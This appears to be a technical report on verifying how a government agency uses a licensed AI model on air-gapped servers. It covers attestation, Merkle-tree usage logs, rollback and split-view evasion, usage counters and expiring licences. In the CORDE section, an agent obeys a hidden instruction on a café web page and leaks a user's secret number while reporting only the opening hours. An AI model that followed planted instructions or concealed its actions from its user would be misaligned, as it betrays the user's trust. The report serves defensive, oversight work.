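The protected version was about 110 times slower than the GPU. The paper's summary lists its cost as 21.7 times as much, but that is the ratio for the unprotected cores; the prices in the table imply about 48 times for the protected version. Almost all of the slowdown comes from running without a GPU. On the same number of cores, protection reduced speed by only about 10 percent, but it doubled the cost because it required renting a larger machine. Compression probably accounts for most of the lost accuracy, since the unprotected cores also ran the compressed model and scored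 about the same.

The prototype therefore shows that the protocol works on a model far smaller than those the Pentagon uses. Schnabl and colleagues left GPU support for later work. They also had to trust Amazon, which makes and operates the protected hardware, so they did not test a case where the operator's interests oppose the developer's.

The agency and the developer could use the same idea to settle which model they had agreed on. They could choose a test of how often the model refuses requests for domestic surveillance, run it on the agency's servers, and release only the signed score. That would be more informative than a redacted contract clause about refusal rates. The signed answers would be harder to release because they are tied to hashes of the prompts, and outsiders might guess short prompts.

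### Attestation across an air gap

Attestation can work without a network connection, because a signature is still valid when it is delivered on a disc. However, the verifier needs current information from the chip makers to know whether they have revoked a certificate or found a flaw in a firmware version.

This is easy if the developer is the verifier. The developer sends a nonce into the building on a disc, receives the signed reports on another, and looks up the makers' latest data on the internet. However, the agency has to let the reports out, and its security staff may object because the reports identify its chips and firmware versions (see the later discussion of security authorization).

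If the agency runs the verifier inside the classified network, it has to bring the makers' data in. Intel's *Cache Management Flows* describes an offline mode for this. Staff export a file that identifies the servers and carry it to a computer with an internet connection. There they download the certificates, revocation lists and details of acceptable firmware, then carry them back and load them into a local store. The data used for checking reports expire 30 days after download, so a facility that runs continuously has to repeat the import at least a dozen times a year. When Intel announces a security flaw, staff also have to fetch new certificates for all the affected servers.

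AMD's system works similarly. *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, by the security-software company Anjuna, describes how staff copy each chip's certificates to the Anjuna server and load AMD's revocation list into the verifier. The verifier rejects a list if AMD did not sign it, if it is older than the stored one, or if it has expired. Without a current list, attestation fails.

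NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a program that checks a GPU on the customer's own machine but still contacts NVIDIA's cloud for reference values and revocation data. For air-gapped systems, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers Trust Outpost, a product that stores both kinds of data on the premises and is available only by agreement with NVIDIA. Elsewhere, NVIDIA cites an advantage of keeping reference values outside the customer's infrastructure, which is that a compromised customer system cannot affect them. A local store gives up part of that advantage because the agency might keep using an old set of values, although it could not forge them, since NVIDIA signs them.

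The nonce protects against replayed reports, because a report the agency saved in January cannot contain a number the developer first chose in March. But a nonce that travels by disc dates the report only loosely. If the developer sends one on March 1 and the report comes back on March 15, the chip could have signed it at any point in those two weeks. The agency could have run the approved software for an hour, collected the report, and then restarted the server with different software. Over a network, the developer could demand an answer within seconds and ask again every few minutes. Conditional key release makes the switch less useful, because the replacement software could not decrypt the weights.

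The agency could also pass the nonce to a different genuine server that it keeps for this purpose. To detect this, the developer would need to record the chips' identities when the agency installs them, and accept reports only from those chips.

A verifier run by the agency gives the developer much weaker evidence because the agency sets its clock and configuration. Anjuna's product also has an emergency override that suspends revocation checks. The agency may have good reasons to use the override when a disc is late, but the developer would see only "passed". The agency could run the verifier in a trusted execution environment and attest to the verifier as well, but the developer would then have to check the verifier's own report, which would still have to leave the building.

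### Testing a vendor's offline claim

At least one company, Fortanix, which sells attestation and key-management software, already markets this technology for classified work. In *Fortanix Confidential AI for Air-Gapped Defense AI*, Shaik (2026) writes for the company that its product can verify processors and GPUs without a connection and that its trust infrastructure is "fully self-contained within the classified network boundary".

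The technical documentation partly supports him. Fortanix has published an architecture for running its attestation manager on a customer's premises, and the Intel, AMD and NVIDIA procedures show that offline checks are possible. But nine months before Shaik's article, Fortanix (2025) described its GPU attestation as relying on NVIDIA's remote service. The configuration NVIDIA validated with Fortanix's software also has outbound connections to Fortanix for attestation and keys. NVIDIA's only additional guidance for air-gapped sites is that customers should store the GPU reference values in advance. These documents describe how disconnected operation could work but report no test of it.

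The term "self-contained" is also too strong, because the certificates, revocation lists and reference values all come from the chip makers. Some of them expire within weeks, so a network can operate without a connection only if replacements are delivered to it.

The larger problem for a developer is that Fortanix's system generates, stores and releases the keys inside the classified environment, and they never leave it. Shaik presents this as a benefit, and it would be one for an agency worried about spies and dishonest contractors. But it also puts the key service in the customer's building, where Pattern Labs and Anthropic's warning applies unless the hardware module can withstand attacks by the customer itself. Fortanix says its module is certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, a US government standard that includes resistance to tampering. Shaik's article covers protecting the agency and its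 models from rogue insiders, but not the case of an agency that wants to break its supplier's terms.

### A valid report on the 64 processors

Suppose the agency agrees to everything a developer could reasonably ask for. The developer chooses the nonce, checks the reports itself, and holds the only key to the weights, which it has delivered only in encrypted form. On March 15 it receives reports from all eight servers, and every value matches.

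It now has good evidence that the 64 GPUs are genuine and that their firmware has no flaw known to the maker. It also knows that at some moment since March 1, the servers had loaded the agreed model and monitor. If the approved software sends every request through the monitor and offers no other way to reach the model, analysts could not have bypassed the monitor while that software was running. A second copy could run only on a machine to which the developer had released the key, unless someone had broken the hardware or found a flaw in the software.

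The reports would not contain the monitor's scores or a count of the month's requests. The monitor would have to record both, and the record would have to survive on storage the agency controls.

The reports also would not show where the messages came from. The agency's other computers, which collect the messages and control what happens to the translations, are outside the protected environment. An analyst could use those computers to strip the names and addresses from Americans' messages and submit only the text, without changing the eight servers' measurements.

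## Tamper-evident usage logs

The monitor on the agency's eight servers has to store its records on the agency's own disks, where an administrator can change any file. A tamper-evident log lets anyone who kept one short value from before a change detect that change, but it does not prevent it. In the invented case, each entry in the March log holds one request, the hash of the model that answered it, and the monitor's risk score.

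### Chain, tree and signed head

The simplest such log is a hash chain, which works like the register of measurements in attestation. Each hash covers a new entry and the previous hash:

hash 1 = hash(entry 1)

hash 2 = hash(entry 2, hash 1)

hash 3 = hash(entry 3, hash 2)

If an administrator edits entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. The administrator can recalculate them all, but the last hash will no longer match the developer's copy. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) applies a hash chain to models that keep adapting after release, because a company could otherwise erase an inconvenient part of a model's history.

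Tamper-evident logging predates current AI. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) credits early designs, including "forward-secure" logs, to Schneier and Kelsey and to Bellare and Yee. In these logs, the machine regularly replaces its secret key and deletes the old one, so an intruder who takes over on Tuesday cannot forge Monday's entries. This gives less protection against an owner who controlled the machine on Monday and could have copied that day's key.

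A chain is awkward for checking a single entry. To confirm that entry 500 belongs to a log of a million, a reader has to work through everything after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in pairs. With eight entries, the log software hashes each entry, then hashes the results two at a time until a single hash, the root, remains:

```
                    root
              /              \
         H1234                H5678
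        /     \              /     \
     H12       H34        H56       H78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   H1   H2   H3   H4    H5   H6   H7   H8
```

Suppose an inspector knows the root and wants to check that entry 3 is in the log. The agency gives her entry 3 and three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. She hashes the entry to get H3, combines H3 with H4 to get H34, combines H12 with H34 to get H1234, and combines H1234 with H5678. If the result equals the root, entry 3 is in the log at that position. The three hashes are an inclusion proof, which lets her check the entry without reading the other seven.

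Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) needs 20 hashes, which at 32 bytes each is 640 bytes. *RFC 9162* gives exact rules for building the tree, including for logs whose length is not a power of two. The rules also put one marker byte in front of an entry and a different one in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

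Finally, the software signs a short statement, called the signed tree head, containing the root, the number of entries and the time. As with a usage receipt, attestation can show the developer that the approved software signed it.

### Lessons from Certificate Transparency

A developer that receives a head every ten days also needs to check that each new log extends the old one. Suppose the March 10 head covers four entries and has the root H1234, and the March 20 head covers eight. To show that the first four entries are unchanged, the agency supplies H5678 as a consistency proof. The developer combines it with the old root and checks that the result is the new root. If someone had altered entry 2 in the meantime, it would be infeasible to find a value of H5678 that passed this check. Laurie and colleagues put the maximum length of a consistency proof at one hash more than an inclusion proof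 needs, or 21 hashes for a log of about a million entries.

The largest test of these structures is Certificate Transparency, a system for monitoring the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and used its keys to create hundreds of false ones. Engineers responded by setting up public logs of certificates. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises to include it in at least two logs. The system has exposed misconduct. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) cites the rogue certificates from the security company Symantec that turned up in the logs.

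But a log is useful only if somebody reads it. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), a Croatian issuer created twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's IP addresses between February 2024 and August 2025, and they appeared in public logs. Cloudflare runs such logs and sells alerts about suspicious certificates, yet it learned of these from outsiders. Its alerts did not cover IP addresses, and it had left alerts off for some of its domains because they produced too much noise. A million translation requests a month would pose the same problem. A later section discusses what might read them.

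Honest operators also break their logs. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six of the failures, the log never included a certificate after issuing a promise to do so, often because the software issued promises before updating the tree. Ayer advises operators to issue the promise only after the software has signed and stored a new tree head.

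Ayer blames two failures on cosmic rays. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) explains how the damage from a single wrong bit can be permanent. One bit had flipped in the stored hash of an entry that came after more than 65 million others. Repairing the log would have meant finding data that produced the damaged hash, which is infeasible, so Chrome retired the log. An agency could fail a check for the same innocent reason, so an AI licence would need to state what happens in that case.

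### Keeping the log classified

Certificate logs are public, but the agency's log would contain its prompts and be classified. The agency could keep the log in the building and release only the signed head, which takes up little more than 100 bytes. (Whether security rules would allow even that is discussed under security authorization.) The developer could read only the time and the number of entries from the head. It could store the head for years, and the agency could not change the March log without creating a mismatch with the stored head.

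Later, an inspector with a clearance brings the developer's copy of the head into the building to check the log. She can ask for the full log and recompute the root. She can also ask for entries at positions the developer chose at random after receiving the head, each with its 20-hash proof. If 1 percent of the entries broke the ban on domestic surveillance, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only one entry in 10,000 did, the chance would fall to about 3 percent. Sampling can therefore reveal routine abuse, but a person or program has to read the whole log to find a few improper requests.

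Nobody appears to have tried this arrangement on a classified network, but researchers have proposed related logs for other AI records. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends one for attested records of how a model scored funding applications, and *Right to History* (2026) applies the technique to the actions of AI agents.

### Guessable prompts and random values

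An outsider who has only a log's head would have to guess every entry correctly to work out the log's contents. An inclusion proof reveals more. If the agency declassifies entry 3 to settle a dispute and sends it to the developer with its proof, the proof contains H4, the hash of a request that is still secret.

Suppose the developer already knows the model's hash and suspects that entry 4 reads "Summarise everything about" followed by a name. If it has a list of ten million names and the risk score runs from 0 to 99, there are a billion possible entries. A machine that computes a billion hashes per second can try them all in one second. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, similarly warns companies about hashed personal data. In 2012 its chief technologist wrote that recovering a Social Security number from its hash took less time than getting a cup of coffee, and the agency's staff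 now say it takes seconds.

The remedy is to add a secret random value, known as a salt, to each entry before hashing it:

H4 = hash(random value 4, entry 4)

Guessing the prompt correctly is now useless without the random value. OpenWallet Foundation's *Selective Disclosure Mechanics* lists the usual requirements for these values: they must be unpredictable, at least 128 bits long, and never reused. A machine making a billion billion guesses per second would need about eleven trillion years to try all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit values. If a value were reused, two identical entries would have the same hash, and an outsider could see that the request had been repeated.

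The result is a hiding commitment, which conceals the entry, but the agency cannot later find a different entry and random value that fit the same hash. At the inspection, the agency shows the inspector the entry and its random value, and she recalculates the hash. The agency therefore has to preserve the random values as carefully as the entries, because if it loses the 16-byte random value for entry 4, nobody can verify that entry.

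The number of entries is still visible, and a sudden increase could hint at an operation. The IETF's *RFC 9901*, an internet standard for revealing selected fields of a signed document, recommends adding decoy hashes when the number of fields could reveal something. The agency could similarly add decoy entries to keep its log the same length every month. But if nobody could open the decoys, the agency could disguise a forbidden request as one. Each decoy would need to be a commitment to the word "empty", which the inspector could open and check. The decoys would also prevent the developer from counting the month's requests.

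### Entries never written

None of this protects an entry that never reaches the log. The FBI's unlogged searches would have left a perfectly consistent Merkle tree.

One defence is to have the software write the log entry and wait for confirmation that it was recorded before passing the request to the model. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes software that produces durable receipts for individual AI policy decisions, though it has no outside witnesses. On the 64 processors, this defence works only if attestation and encrypted weights block every other route to the model.

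Another defence is to give people receipts that they can check against the log. Treitz's formal analysis of Certificate Transparency found that the basic system can identify the culprit behind a false certificate only if the logs are honest, because a dishonest log can promise to include a certificate and then leave it out. Chrome partly closes this gap by sending a random selection of the certificates and promises encountered by users who opt in to a Google monitor, which looks for them in the logs. If each of *n* false certificates has a probability *p* of being checked, the probability of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

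The agency's analysts could receive a signed receipt for each request and pass one in every hundred to the inspector general. If someone then deleted 100 log entries, the chance of detection would be 63 percent. However, analysts involved in a secret programme might not forward their receipts. The receipts also have to reach the inspector through a channel that the log's administrators don't control. To address the risk that the inspector ignores the receipts, Treitz sketches an extension in which the monitor (here, the inspector) must sign for what it has seen. The signature could later be used as evidence against an inspector who denied having seen an entry.

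### Two histories and old snapshots

A log's operator can keep two versions, each internally consistent, and show them to different readers, which is called a split view. Laurie and colleagues concede that because of this, users of Certificate Transparency must treat each log as a trusted third party. Split views can also happen by accident. Ayer records an operator who reused a real log's key for a test log in 2016, and another who connected a test log to a live system in 2020.

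The agency might create a split view by sending the developer heads from a sanitised log and showing the inspector the full one, or the reverse. Readers can catch this by comparing their heads, which is easy with only two readers because the inspector can bring the developer's head into the building and check it against the log she is shown. Readers can also rely on witnesses, independent parties that sign a head only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. Witnesses would be harder to arrange, since one inside the building would probably work for the government and one outside could sign only the heads that the agency exported.

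A mismatch would show that the agency had kept two histories, but not what it had hidden. Treitz similarly concludes that sharing heads among readers can expose a dishonest log but cannot establish whether anyone issued a false certificate.

A simpler attack is to restore an old copy of the log, known as a rollback. An administrator could save the log on Friday, let analysts run forbidden requests over the weekend, and restore Friday's copy on Monday. Every signature in that copy is genuine, so checking signatures won't reveal the rollback. Detecting it requires a record, kept outside the log, that the log had grown. This could be a monotonic counter, which the next section covers, or a group of protected machines that hold the latest state in memory and must agree on each update. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a group,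 built with software called the Confidential Consortium Framework.

In an isolated facility, the agency owns the counter and all the machines in the group, so the developer's collection of exported heads is the only record the agency cannot roll back. Rolling the log back to a point before the last exported head would fail the consistency check, but the agency could erase entries written after that head without failing it. The agency would have up to a month to erase entries if heads are exported monthly, or up to a day if they are exported daily.

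### Lost logs and false labels

An agency could also destroy the whole log. The developer's heads would prove that a log with a million entries had existed, but nobody could reconstruct the entries from them. The defence is to keep copies with another body, such as the inspector general, that is cleared to hold the classified contents and has storage the agency's administrators cannot reach. The licence could also treat a missing log as a breach, whatever the cause. That would be harsh if the log were lost in an accidental fire, but without such a rule, an agency that had broken the licence would face a lighter penalty for destroying the evidence than for showing it.

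Cryptography offers even less protection against false labels. If analysts must enter a purpose with each request and one types "foreign military" above a message from a family in Texas, the log will preserve the false label and prove that nobody has altered it. If analysts sign their entries with personal keys that the agency does not share or reissue, an inspector can at least identify who entered the label. Recording the message itself and letting software or the inspector classify it would help more.

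The paper on grant evaluation includes a check that could also help here. A verifier compares the hash of the file the model read with the hash of the original in the funding body's submission system. An inspector could similarly compare each message in the usage log with the record in the system that collected it. That record would still contain any names and addresses an analyst had removed, so the comparison would reveal the removal. The collection system would need its own reliable log, and the agency would have to let the inspector search both logs. Honest analysts often submit excerpts, so many mismatches would be innocent.

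### Recording data before it leaves

The most complete published system of this kind is CORDE, which Shiina and colleagues at the company Acompany described in November 2026. Confidential computing keeps a user's prompt inside a trusted execution environment, but an AI agent working for the user may need to send part of it to a search engine, and the provider may want some information for safety monitoring. CORDE's "confine or declare" rule keeps data derived from the prompt inside the environment by default. The data can leave only after the system has recorded their exact contents, the recipient and a reason in a log that the user can read.

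The model and the log run in separate protected environments. Before anything leaves the model's environment, that environment sends a declaration to the log and waits for confirmation. A programming library enforces this order by wrapping the user's data in a special type, which the program cannot send outside until the log has accepted the declaration. An automatic checker looks for code that might bypass the wrapper.

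The log numbers each user's declarations consecutively. A user who requests them supplies a fresh random number, and the log signs it together with the latest declaration's number. If the latest declaration is number 40, the user checks that declarations 1 to 40 are all there. To prevent a split view, the log creates its own key pair when it starts. The public key identifies the log, and the user checks that the model's environment is sending declarations to the log with that key.

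In one demonstration, a user gave an agent a secret reference number and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address. The agent followed the instruction and told the user only the opening hours, but the log contained a declaration that included the number.

Shiina and colleagues measured CORDE's overhead on 723 tasks that required many calls to outside services, using one NVIDIA H100 GPU and an open model, Qwen3-32B. The average task took 154.34 seconds with declarations and 153.66 without, an increase of 0.44 percent. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, and the log could accept about 880 per second. All 13,402 requests that the outside services received matched a declaration. The agent completed only 13 percent of the tasks both with and without CORDE, so the comparison is still fair.

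This speed would be ample for the agency, since a million requests spread over March average one every 2.7 seconds. But CORDE in its current form would not record any of them, because its rules do not count an encrypted reply to the user as a disclosure. An analyst could translate messages all month without creating an entry. A version for licence checking would have to declare every request, including those whose answers never leave the building.

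CORDE's security also depends on assumptions about the operator, some of which are more doubtful than others when the customer runs everything. Users must be satisfied that the software does what its designers intend, which could be the case at the agency if the two sides used a reproducible build. The assumption that the hardware keeps its operator out is more doubtful there, as a later section explains. CORDE also assumes that nobody can copy the log's protected memory or restore an earlier version of it.

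CORDE's users can read their own records at any time, but the developer cannot, so an inspector would have to read them on the developer's behalf. CORDE also relies on a trustworthy system for identifying users. The agency issues its analysts' accounts, so it could create an extra one whose records the inspector wouldn't know to request. A single numbered sequence for all requests would be safer here than CORDE's separate sequence for each user.

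Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider will avoid any cheating that would cause a visible error, because users would stop trusting the service. Of their assumptions, this one fits an intelligence agency least, since an agency has less to lose than a commercial provider and might accept some errors to preserve secrecy. A deliberate deletion can also look like a crash. If too many of the log's machines fail at once, CORDE starts a new log with a new key and cannot recover the old one. An agency that wanted to delete records could therefore switch off all the machines and report a power failure.

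## Licensed-use counters and expiring licences

If the agency's log vanished in a reported power failure, a counter that kept its value without power would still show roughly how many requests the log had held. Engineers call this a monotonic counter because its value can only go up. Software companies have long used counters and expiring licences to control how much and for how long customers use a product. A developer could license the translation work in the same way and receive a monthly total of requests without the messages themselves.

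### How a metered licence works

The developer's March licence might be a small file that contains the model's hash, the identities of the agency's eight servers, a quota of one million requests, a start and end date, and a licence number.

1. The developer signs the file, and a courier carries it into the building on a disc.
2. The approved software on each server checks the signature with the developer's public key. It also checks the model's hash, the server's identity and the dates.
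3. The software compares the licence number with the highest number it has already accepted, which it keeps in the hardware counter. It rejects an old or repeated number. Otherwise it records the new one and adds the server's share of the quota, 125,000 requests, to its allowance.
4. Before each request, the software subtracts one from the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero or the end date passes, it refuses to run the model.
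5. At the end of the month, the software signs a receipt with the total. Staff carry the receipt out, and the developer sends the April licence.

Most of these checks come from a design for AI chips described in detail in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024). Its licences limit clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

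Software has to count requests, because a chip can count its own cycles but cannot detect where one request ends and the next begins. The total is therefore only as reliable as the attestation of that software. The licence also has to define a request. If analysts pasted 100 messages into each one, a quota of a million requests would cover 100 million messages. Counting tokens instead of requests would largely prevent this.

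### Restored files and wrong clocks

An administrator could roll back the allowance in the same way as the log, by using it up and then restoring the server's files from a March 5 backup. The software can prevent this by incrementing the hardware counter each time it saves its state and writing the new value into the files. If the restored files contain a 7 and the hardware counter is at 8, the software does not start.

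Many chips already have a counter like this, which stops owners from reinstalling old firmware with known flaws. Petrie suggests recording licences the same way, using spare eFuses, which are microscopic fuses that a chip can burn but not restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare, too few to burn one per request.

If each server burned one fuse per monthly licence, 100 spare fuses would last more than eight years. But the running count would be held in memory that is erased when the power fails, so the server could lose the rest of its monthly share of 125,000 requests. Splitting that share into ten blocks of 12,500 would limit the loss to one block, but the server would then burn ten fuses a month and use up all 100 in ten months.

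Petrie proposes that chips without secure storage send a fresh request, containing random data, each time they start. On a classified network, that would mean waiting for a courier after every restart.

Expiry dates are harder to enforce than quotas because a disconnected server cannot check the time over the internet, and an administrator can set its clock back. In the guide to its offline licence server, which customers run on their own premises, NVIDIA simply tells them to set the date and time accurately. This may be enough for customers who do not intend to cheat.

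A more suspicious developer could have the software remember the latest signed date it has seen, on a licence or a revocation list for example, and reject any earlier one. This works only while new dates keep arriving, and an agency that kept its clock behind could also withhold the discs that carry them. The software could also limit running time by counting cycles. A 31-day licence would allow about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ cycles at the speed above. The agency could spread those cycles over two months by switching the servers off at night, but as long as the count survived restarts, it could not get more than 31 days of computing from the licence.

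### From software keys to AI chips

The offline licence with an end date is decades old. FlexLM, a licence manager whose copyright notice goes back to 1989, let users "borrow" a licence from their company's server and work without a connection until a set date. Intel used FlexLM for its programming tools.

Microsoft now sells AI services, including translation and speech recognition, on similar terms for networks with no internet connection. According to Microsoft's *Containers in disconnected (offline) environments*, the customer connects once to download a licence file, which stops working after its end date. Microsoft says the file is also a key that decrypts parts of the software, so deleting the date check would not be enough to run the software without a licence. While disconnected, the software writes usage records to a folder the customer provides and can produce monthly totals for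 each service. It runs on any compatible Linux machine, so the customer controls the computer that counts usage.

In January 2024, two American think tanks proposed building licence checks into AI chips, mainly to make smuggled chips useless. Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) outlined a hardened security module for CNAS that would go in every high-performance data-centre chip. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues) described "Offline Licensing", in which a chip drops to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that RAND also noted that NVIDIA's H100 already counts its calculations and data transfers, and that new logic could cap those counts. Ansari considers the existing counters weak against a determined owner because firmware can access them and engineers designed them for debugging.

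Petrie's design followed in April 2024. It needed only a firmware update, and Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. Petrie wrote that the design was probably simpler than the limits NVIDIA put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, because a licence check does not have to distinguish one kind of work from another. Because the design did not make that distinction, it could not detect surveillance.

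Two years later, Ansari still classed on-chip metering and hardware-enforced licences as needing research and development, a category for ideas without working prototypes. Ansari cited an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. In a later design, Petrie proposed spreading thousands of small licence-checking circuits across a chip, each able to disable part of it. Ten thousand of them would use less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors, so chip space is not the obstacle.

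RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, the nearest commercial product, which let customers pay to unlock features already built into their processors, either once or according to use. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting code in November 2025 and appears to have abandoned the programme. Critics thought customers were paying twice for the same circuits, and an agency that owned its 64 processors might well have a similar complaint.

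Congress has focused on where chips are rather than how much they are used. The Chip Security Act would require makers to verify the location of advanced chips through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips. In November 2026, lawmakers were considering it for the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a congressman's account that Nvidia's representatives said the company could do this, although the industry's trade association had called the requirement "potentially infeasible". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version applies to chips exported to or moved within foreign countries, and it would not put a usage meter on an American agency's servers.

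Export control can also tolerate more cheating than a use limit can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends periodic authorization for AI chips but concedes that this only reduces the expected number of smuggled chips that work. Petrie likewise worries most about attacks that are cheap to repeat on thousands of chips. But an agency evading its licence would need to defeat the meter on only a few servers.

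### A million requests in March

Suppose the analysts make 941,000 requests in March, and the receipt shows that number. If they had needed 1.2 million, the software would have stopped at a million. If staff had copied everything to a ninth server, the software there would have refused to start because the licence did not list that server. The software would also have refused requests in April until a new licence arrived. The developer would learn of any of these attempts only if the software recorded the attempts it refused as well as the requests it answered. The count would not include requests to an unencrypted copy of the model running under different software.

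The total also helps check the log for missing entries. If the receipt shows 941,000 requests and the log has 940,000 entries, 1,000 are missing. After a power cut, the fuses would give each server's total only to the nearest block of 12,500, so a gap of 1,000 could go unnoticed.

If 1,000 of the 941,000 requests were for domestic surveillance, the receipt would be identical to one for 941,000 lawful translations. Comparing the total with past months would not help much. If the monthly figure normally varies by 30,000, nobody would notice an extra thousand, and the agency could keep the total unchanged by translating a thousand fewer foreign messages.

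A quota does constrain large-scale surveillance. With 59,000 requests left in March, the agency would have to give up 441,000 other requests to screen one message from each of 500,000 residents. But this depends on a tight quota, and the agency would have good reason to ask for spare capacity for emergencies. It also knows its future workload better than the developer does.

Separate counters for each group of users would give the developer more to examine. The March receipt might then look like this:

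| User group | Quota | Requests in March |
|---|---|---|
| Translation desk | 700,000 | 662,000 |
| Logistics office | 250,000 | 236,000 |
| Software testing | 50,000 | 43,000 |

If testing had used only 10,000 requests in February, the developer could ask whether analysts were now using test accounts for real work. But the thousand surveillance requests would still be among the translation desk's 662,000. The agency's administrators also decide who belongs to each group, so if they moved a surveillance team into the translation desk, the software would count the team's requests under that desk.

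Counting by tool requires less trust in the agency. For example, the approved software might be able to connect the model to a database of foreign messages and to another with records about American residents. Because the software makes each connection, it can count them, and the licence can set the quota for the second database to zero. Analysts could get around this by pasting a record into a prompt. Administrators could also load domestic records into the database marked "foreign", since the software can detect only which database it has opened.

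The developer could instead license particular applications. A translation program that accepts only a document and a target language would be much less useful for compiling a profile of someone than a general chat window. The count would still show only how many translations the program made, not whose messages they were.

Microsoft's meters record a name and a quantity for each service, which works because the seller's software can detect which service ran. The software can't similarly determine whether a message came from a foreign army or a family in Texas. A person or a classifier must label the message, as the next section discusses. Outsiders could also learn more about the agency's operations from finer counts, so its security staff may refuse to release them.

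### A licence that lapses during an operation

The main objection to a licence that blocks use when it expires is that it might do so at the worst moment. If the March licence ends while analysts are using the model to translate intercepted calls for a hostage rescue, and the disc with the April licence is still waiting for a security inspection, the model stops at midnight. The developer could also stop the model deliberately by withholding the April licence during a dispute.

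The Pentagon accused Anthropic of being able to disable its models remotely, and the company answered that it had no "remote kill switch". A developer that issued monthly licences could not truthfully say this, whatever procurement law allowed, because it could disable a model by not renewing the licence. Ansari thinks the main objection to disabling chips remotely is political, because many states would not accept another party having that power over them.

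Licences on disconnected systems can also come close to lapsing through ordinary confusion. In *How to extend validity of disconnected container license?* (Ghosh, 2024), a contractor asked for help with a customer's trial of Microsoft speech recognition on an air-gapped system after the software warned that its licence would expire in three days. A Microsoft employee replied within two hours that trials last three months, after which the customer must buy an annual licence or connect to the internet. Microsoft allows up to ten business days to decide on an application for offline use, so a customer who needed a new approval could not count on getting it before the licence expired. The software may also fail to start with its existing licence file after an update.

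Longer licence terms would make a lapse rarer and easier to plan for. Microsoft's offline plans run for one year, and the files for NVIDIA's offline licence server are valid for three years. But a developer that found a breach in the second month of a three-year licence would wait 34 months before refusing to renew had any effect, and by then the agency would probably want a newer model.

Petrie suggests storing several licences on a chip so that use continues when one runs out. The developer could keep the agency supplied three months ahead, which would cover a late disc and let the agency keep working for those three months in a dispute. To stop owners from building up a larger reserve, Petrie would have the issuer ask for attested proof that they had used earlier licences before it sends more.

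A grace period would let the software keep running, with warnings, for perhaps 30 days after the end date. This would help if a courier is late, but would only postpone the stoppage if the developer refuses to renew. RAND's 1 percent fallback is less abrupt than a complete stop. Applied to the monthly quota, it would leave about 320 requests a day, which might cover the most urgent messages in a rescue but not a large operation.

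An emergency override would let a senior official continue past any limit by entering a code. The software could burn a fuse and add a log entry each time, so the agency could not later deny having used it. If the developer allowed only three overrides a year, the licence would still block use of the model in a fourth emergency, which was the original objection. With no maximum, the agency could declare an emergency every month, and the licence would in effect never limit its use. Unlimited overrides still seem better, because the developer would at least see how often the agency used them.

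The developer need not be the only party with the power to refuse renewal. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. To protect against stolen keys, Petrie similarly proposes requiring perhaps two-thirds of the approved regulators to sign each licence. The developer, the agency's inspector general and an independent company could each hold a key, with any two able to renew the licence. The developer then could not stop the model alone, and a thief with one key could not renew the licence. However, the government might pressure both the inspector general and the company.

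The lapse objection does not apply if the counter reports use but never blocks it. Cisco, which makes network equipment, adopted this approach for most of its licences so that licensing "does not interrupt the operations of your network". Cisco's *Information About Smart Licensing Using Policy* describes how devices record and report which licences they are using. For ordinary subscriptions, the first report is due within 90 days by default, and another is due every 90 days after that. A chip on the device signs the reports, according to Cisco (2024), and staff can export them as files. Some Cisco equipment supports this even on "dark networks", the company's term for networks with no outside connection.

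Cisco makes an exception for features that US export law restricts, such as high-speed encryption on some routers. The customer must install an authorization code before using them. A licence for the 64 processors could similarly require the developer's permission to start the model on a new server, then count requests without blocking them. The developer would need to approve a few spare servers in advance. Otherwise, if a server failed during an operation, its replacement could not run the model until the developer gave permission.

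Under such a licence, the model would keep running even if the agency exceeded its quota or stopped sending receipts. The developer would find out from the signed total or the overdue report, and could withhold the next version of the model until the agency explained.

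## Judging the purpose of use without revealing content

A signed count of 941,000 requests and an intact log would not show whether the agency's analysts obeyed the ban on domestic surveillance. The wording of a request often isn't enough to tell, so someone has to judge what the request was for. The developer can't do this because its staff aren't allowed to read the prompts. The agency and the developer could instead use a classifier inside the protected environment or a reviewer with a security clearance. A mathematical proof could also show that a given verdict came from the agreed classifier.

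### Two matching requests

On the same morning, two analysts each paste 40 Spanish messages into the translation program and type "Translate these and list everyone the sender mentions."

| | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Translate and list the people | The same |
| Messages | Lifts, meals, money owed to a cousin | Much the same |
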